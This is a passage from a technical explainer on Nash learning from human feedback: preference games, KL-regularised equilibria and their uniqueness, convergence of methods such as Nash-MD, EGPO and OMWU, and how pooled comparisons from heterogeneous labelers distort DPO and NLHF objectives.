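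The scores are equal only because the comparisons are spread evenly across the pairs. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses sampled for comparison, so when no scores describe the preferences, the fitted scores depend on how the responses are sampled. Suppose the responses come from a model that gives C a quarter as often as A or B, so people compare A with B four times as often as they compare either with C. The fitted scores for A, B and C are then 0.23, −0.23 and 0. With β = 0.1 and the usual reference probabilities, the best policy answers A 95% of the time, although two thirds of people prefer C to A.

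### Preference as a game

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, P(y ≻ y′), which predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to one, and P(y ≻ y) is one half. Fitting the model is ordinary supervised learning on comparisons. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for a pair doesn't depend on how often that pair was sampled.

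In a cycle there is no best response, so the aim has to change as well. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the average probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

maximise over π: the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

This is a game in which two players each choose a policy and receive its win rate against the other's. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. With finitely many responses, the set of policies is convex, closed and bounded, and the win rate is linear in each player's policy, so von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Either player can get a win rate of one half by copying the other, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every alternative.

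For the cycle, suppose a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against it, A wins with probability 1/2 + (b − c)/6, B with 1/2 + (c − a)/6 and C with 1/2 + (a − b)/6. These three probabilities average 1/2, so at least one response beats the policy more than half the time unless all three equal 1/2. That happens only when a = b = c, so the only equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. The reference model, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, loses to "always C" 53% of the time.

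When the Bradley-Terry model holds and one response has the highest score, always giving that response is both the equilibrium and the policy that maximises reward. The equilibrium and the reward-maximising policy can still differ if training restricts the policy. In an example from Munos and colleagues, responses A, B and C have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must answer A exactly twice as often as B. Answering A two thirds of the time and B one third gives the highest expected score, 0.73. Always answering C scores 0.69, yet people prefer C to the mixture's responses 50.5% of the time.

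The game can have many equilibria. If everyone is indifferent between all responses, every win rate is one half and every policy is an equilibrium. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, write that preference games typically have infinitely many equilibria. Paraphrases would be enough to produce them. If C has two wordings that people find equally good, any split of C's one-third probability between them is an equilibrium. But if people prefer one wording even slightly, and the two do equally well against A and B, the only equilibrium gives the other wording zero probability.

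### Why the KL penalty leaves one equilibrium

Munos and colleagues add the usual penalty for each player, so that the first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) + β·KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

The payoff is concave in π and convex in π′, so an extension of the minimax theorem again guarantees an equilibrium. The game is still symmetric, and the payoffs still add up to one. If two policies are in equilibrium with each other, each is therefore also in equilibrium with itself, and it is enough to look for policies that are their own best response. Against a fixed opponent, finding the best response is the single-score problem with win rates as rewards. An equilibrium policy must therefore satisfy

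π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β)/Z

where P(y ≻ π*) is the win rate of response y against the policy itself. IPO has a solution of the same form, but with a fixed opponent. Here π* is on both sides, so the equation is a fixed-point condition and generally has to be solved numerically.

To prove that it has only one solution, suppose that p and q both satisfy it. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

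log(p(y)/q(y)) = (P(y ≻ p) − P(y ≻ q))/β + a constant

Now multiply both sides by p(y) − q(y) and add up over all responses. The left side becomes KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p). The constant drops out because p and q both sum to one, which leaves the right side as

(P(p ≻ p) − P(p ≻ q) − P(q ≻ p) + P(q ≻ q))/β = (1/2 − 1 + 1/2)/β = 0

Neither divergence can be negative, so both are zero and p = q. The proof works for any preferences, including cycles and ties, because it uses only the fact that the two sides' win rates add up to one. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result for whole conversations, where people compare two finished dialogues and the penalty adds up over the turns.

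These are the equilibria for the cycle with the usual reference model:

| β | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Win rate of "always C" against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 53.3% |
| 1 | 0.507 | 0.286 | 0.208 | 53.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 53.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.343 | 0.315 | 0.342 | 50.5% |
| → 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 50% |

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so they have little effect on the policy unless β is small. At β = 0.1 the policy has changed a lot, but "always C" beats the policy slightly more often than it beats the reference model.

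The equilibrium condition implies that no single response y can beat the policy with a probability above 1/2 + β·log(1/π₀(y)). For C at β = 0.01, this limit is 51.6%. For a long text with a log-probability of −300 at the same β, it is 350%, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The regularised equilibrium is still unique for a language model, but the guarantee that no policy beats it is much weaker than in the original game.

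### Getting the last policy to converge

Training may not converge to the equilibrium even when it is unique. In self-play without a penalty, each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(η·win rate against the current policy) and rescales, where η is the step size. In the cycle, a policy that mostly answers A makes C attractive, a policy that mostly answers C makes B attractive, and so on. The policy circles the equilibrium and drifts further from it in KL divergence at every step. The average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium if the steps are small enough. But deploying that average would mean storing every past version of the model and picking one at random for each response, so developers need the last policy to converge.

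Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, achieves this for the regularised game by having the policy compete against a blend of itself and the reference model. In 2025, researchers proved guarantees for three other methods, each of which improves on Nash-MD's in a different way:

| Method | Equilibrium reached | Error of the last policy | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | regularised | at most 8/(β²·(T + 1)) after T steps | exact updates, separate probability for each response |
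| EGPO | regularised | shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per step | step size η below about 1/(2 × number of responses) |
| OMWU | original | shrinks by a constant factor per step, after an initial phase | some equilibrium uses every response |
| Nash Prox | regularised | approaches zero, up to the network's approximation error | gradients that vanish only near a best response |

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) introduces a method that takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, and uses them to take the real step from the original position. This counters the tendency to circle. With three responses and β = 0.1, EGPO's bound halves about every 49 steps, whereas Nash-MD's bound takes about 80,000 steps to reach 0.01. But the permitted step size shrinks as the number of responses grows. With a million responses, EGPO's bound takes about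 14 million steps to halve, and a language model has far more possible responses than that.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a fine-tuned classifier as the true preference. EGPO's two best checkpoints beat the reference model 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD's, and beat Nash-MD's checkpoints 53–56% of the time. Another method, MPO, did worse than Nash-MD against the reference model but beat Nash-MD directly. These results still fit a single ranking, with MPO first, Nash-MD second and the reference model last, although Zhou and colleagues take them as a sign of non-transitive preferences. Policies can show the same pattern even when a Bradley-Terry model perfectly describes preferences between individual responses.

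Chen and colleagues analyse optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU), a 2018 method that also looks ahead but has no penalty, so it targets the original game. If there are several equilibria, the last policy converges to the one closest to the starting policy in KL divergence. The condition in the table is hard to meet with text. Adding one meaningless string that loses to every other response breaks it, because no equilibrium would use that string. In games with 10 responses, OMWU kept converging, while the regularised methods levelled off at an error set by β. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to test OMWU on a language model.

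The guarantees for EGPO and OMWU assume each response's probability can be adjusted separately. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies policies with shared weights instead. Its proof for plain self-play with a KL penalty requires β to be large enough. The paper's Nash Prox method removes this requirement by adding a second penalty on the distance from a slowly updated copy of the policy. This penalty steadies each stage of training without changing the final target, because the copy moves with the policy. The proof still relies on an approximate form of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which is as questionable for large networks here as it was for nested problems.

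In tests on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a larger model as judge, Nash Prox beat an online version of IPO 56% of the time and an online version of DPO 53% of the time. In a smaller synthetic game, Tiapkin and colleagues found that EGPO's look-ahead step didn't stabilise a neural network. They left EGPO out of the language-model comparison because the existing code was too slow, so the results don't show whether Nash Prox or EGPO works better on language models.

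None of these comparisons shows how much a preference model gains over a reward model. Munos and colleagues' best Nash-MD policy beat an RLHF policy about 60% of the time on a summarisation task, but they caution that the two policies relied on different learned models, which may also have differed in quality.

### Does a mixed policy satisfy anyone?

In the cycle, the equilibrium gives each person their favourite answer a third of the time and their least favourite equally often. A critic could say that this satisfies nobody in particular, but for any single answer, two out of three people would prefer the same alternative.

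Munos and colleagues argue that mixing also reflects the population's make-up better. Suppose one group prefers A to B, a second prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium policy answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to evenly sampled pairs always answers B. If the shares change to 36%, 32% and 32%, the equilibrium probabilities move only slightly, to 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36, but the reward-maximising policy switches entirely to A. The contrast is weaker in practice, because the KL penalty in RLHF makes its solution change smoothly too. The fitted rewards in this example are nearly equal, so the RLHF policy would stay close to the reference model.

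A different objection is that the game counts only average win rates. A response that half the population loves and half hates can have the same average as one that everybody finds acceptable. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* and replace the average with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. The fixed-point equation keeps its form, with risk-adjusted win rates replacing ordinary ones, and they prove that the equilibrium is still unique. Their fast convergence result requires β to exceed a term that depends on the risk measure. In their experiments, safety improved with no statistically significant loss in the ordinary win rate. A developer still has to choose the risk measure, which determines how much the worst outcomes count.

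The equilibrium also depends on the reference model, as the fixed-point equation shows. As with a single score, it excludes any response that the reference model never gives. Munos and colleagues defend the penalty by arguing that the preference model is most accurate for responses like those the reference model gives. Dropping the penalty wouldn't entirely remove the dependence. When the original game has many equilibria, the one OMWU reaches depends on the starting policy, which in practice would usually be the reference model.

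### Whose preferences the comparisons contain

The preference model describes a population, and pooling the comparisons loses information about the people in it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) assumes that people belong to types and that each type follows its own Bradley-Terry model. The mixture of these models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model.

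Suppose a population consists of three equally large types of people. The first type prefers A to B by 4 points, and the other two prefer B to A by 1.2 points each. On average A is ahead by 0.53 points, but B wins 51.8% of the pooled comparisons. A population in which everyone preferred B by 0.07 points would produce the same win rate, so anonymous comparisons can't distinguish the two populations. NLHF would choose B in both, even though A has the higher average score in the first.

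Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, a weighted sum of the types' scores (plus a constant) is the only aggregate whose ranking of responses doesn't depend on which scores are used to represent the preferences. Adding a constant to all of one type's scores leaves its predicted comparisons unchanged, but it can change the ranking under other aggregates. Suppose the aim is to maximise the score of the worse-off type, and one type gives A and B scores of 2 and 0 while another gives them 0 and 1. Adding 10 to the first type's scores makes B the better choice, and adding 10 to the second type's makes A better. A weighted sum avoids this problem, and Shirali and colleagues take equal weight for each person, which gives the average, as the natural choice. Even with equal weights, people who choose more consistently have more influence on the result, because their score differences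 are larger.

DPO doesn't maximise this average. With enough data and an unrestricted policy, its implicit rewards rank responses by their average win rate against the sampled alternatives, a rule that voting theorists call the Borda count. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one type of reader strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones:

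| Type of reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average score, but they beat both alternatives 50.3% of the time, so DPO ranks them first. A preference model doesn't help here, because the equilibrium of the unregularised game is to write the summary that beats both alternatives, which is medium, every time.

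In another of their examples, with two types and three responses, raising the share of one response among the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which response DPO ranks first. NLHF avoids this fault because its equilibrium doesn't depend on the sampling once the preference model is accurate. The effect also appears in scores that Shirali and colleagues estimated from a Pew survey of 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car. The Borda count's top answer was only the second or third choice of each political group, and a modest change in the sampling replaced it with another.

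How much a developer can learn about the average score depends on what the data record about the labelers. If every comparison is anonymous, no method can recover the average score in general. If each comparison comes with a second one by the same person, Shirali and colleagues can approximately correct DPO's objective. If every type of labeler labels every pair, there is a loss that leads to the right policy as the data grow, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree.

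Agreement is informative because the odds that all types choose A rather than all choosing B equal the product of the types' separate odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of that product is the sum of the types' score differences. In the example with three types, this sum is 4 − 1.2 − 1.2 = 1.6, three times the average lead of 0.53. But the three types agree on only about 6% of such comparisons, so the loss would discard the other 94%. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss that trains the policy directly on comparisons can use the discarded comparisons and still lead to the right policy.

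A developer can use all the labels by fitting a separate reward model for each type of labeler and averaging the scores. The average is a single score, so the KL-penalised problem has its usual unique solution. This requires training and storing several reward models and knowing each labeler's type.
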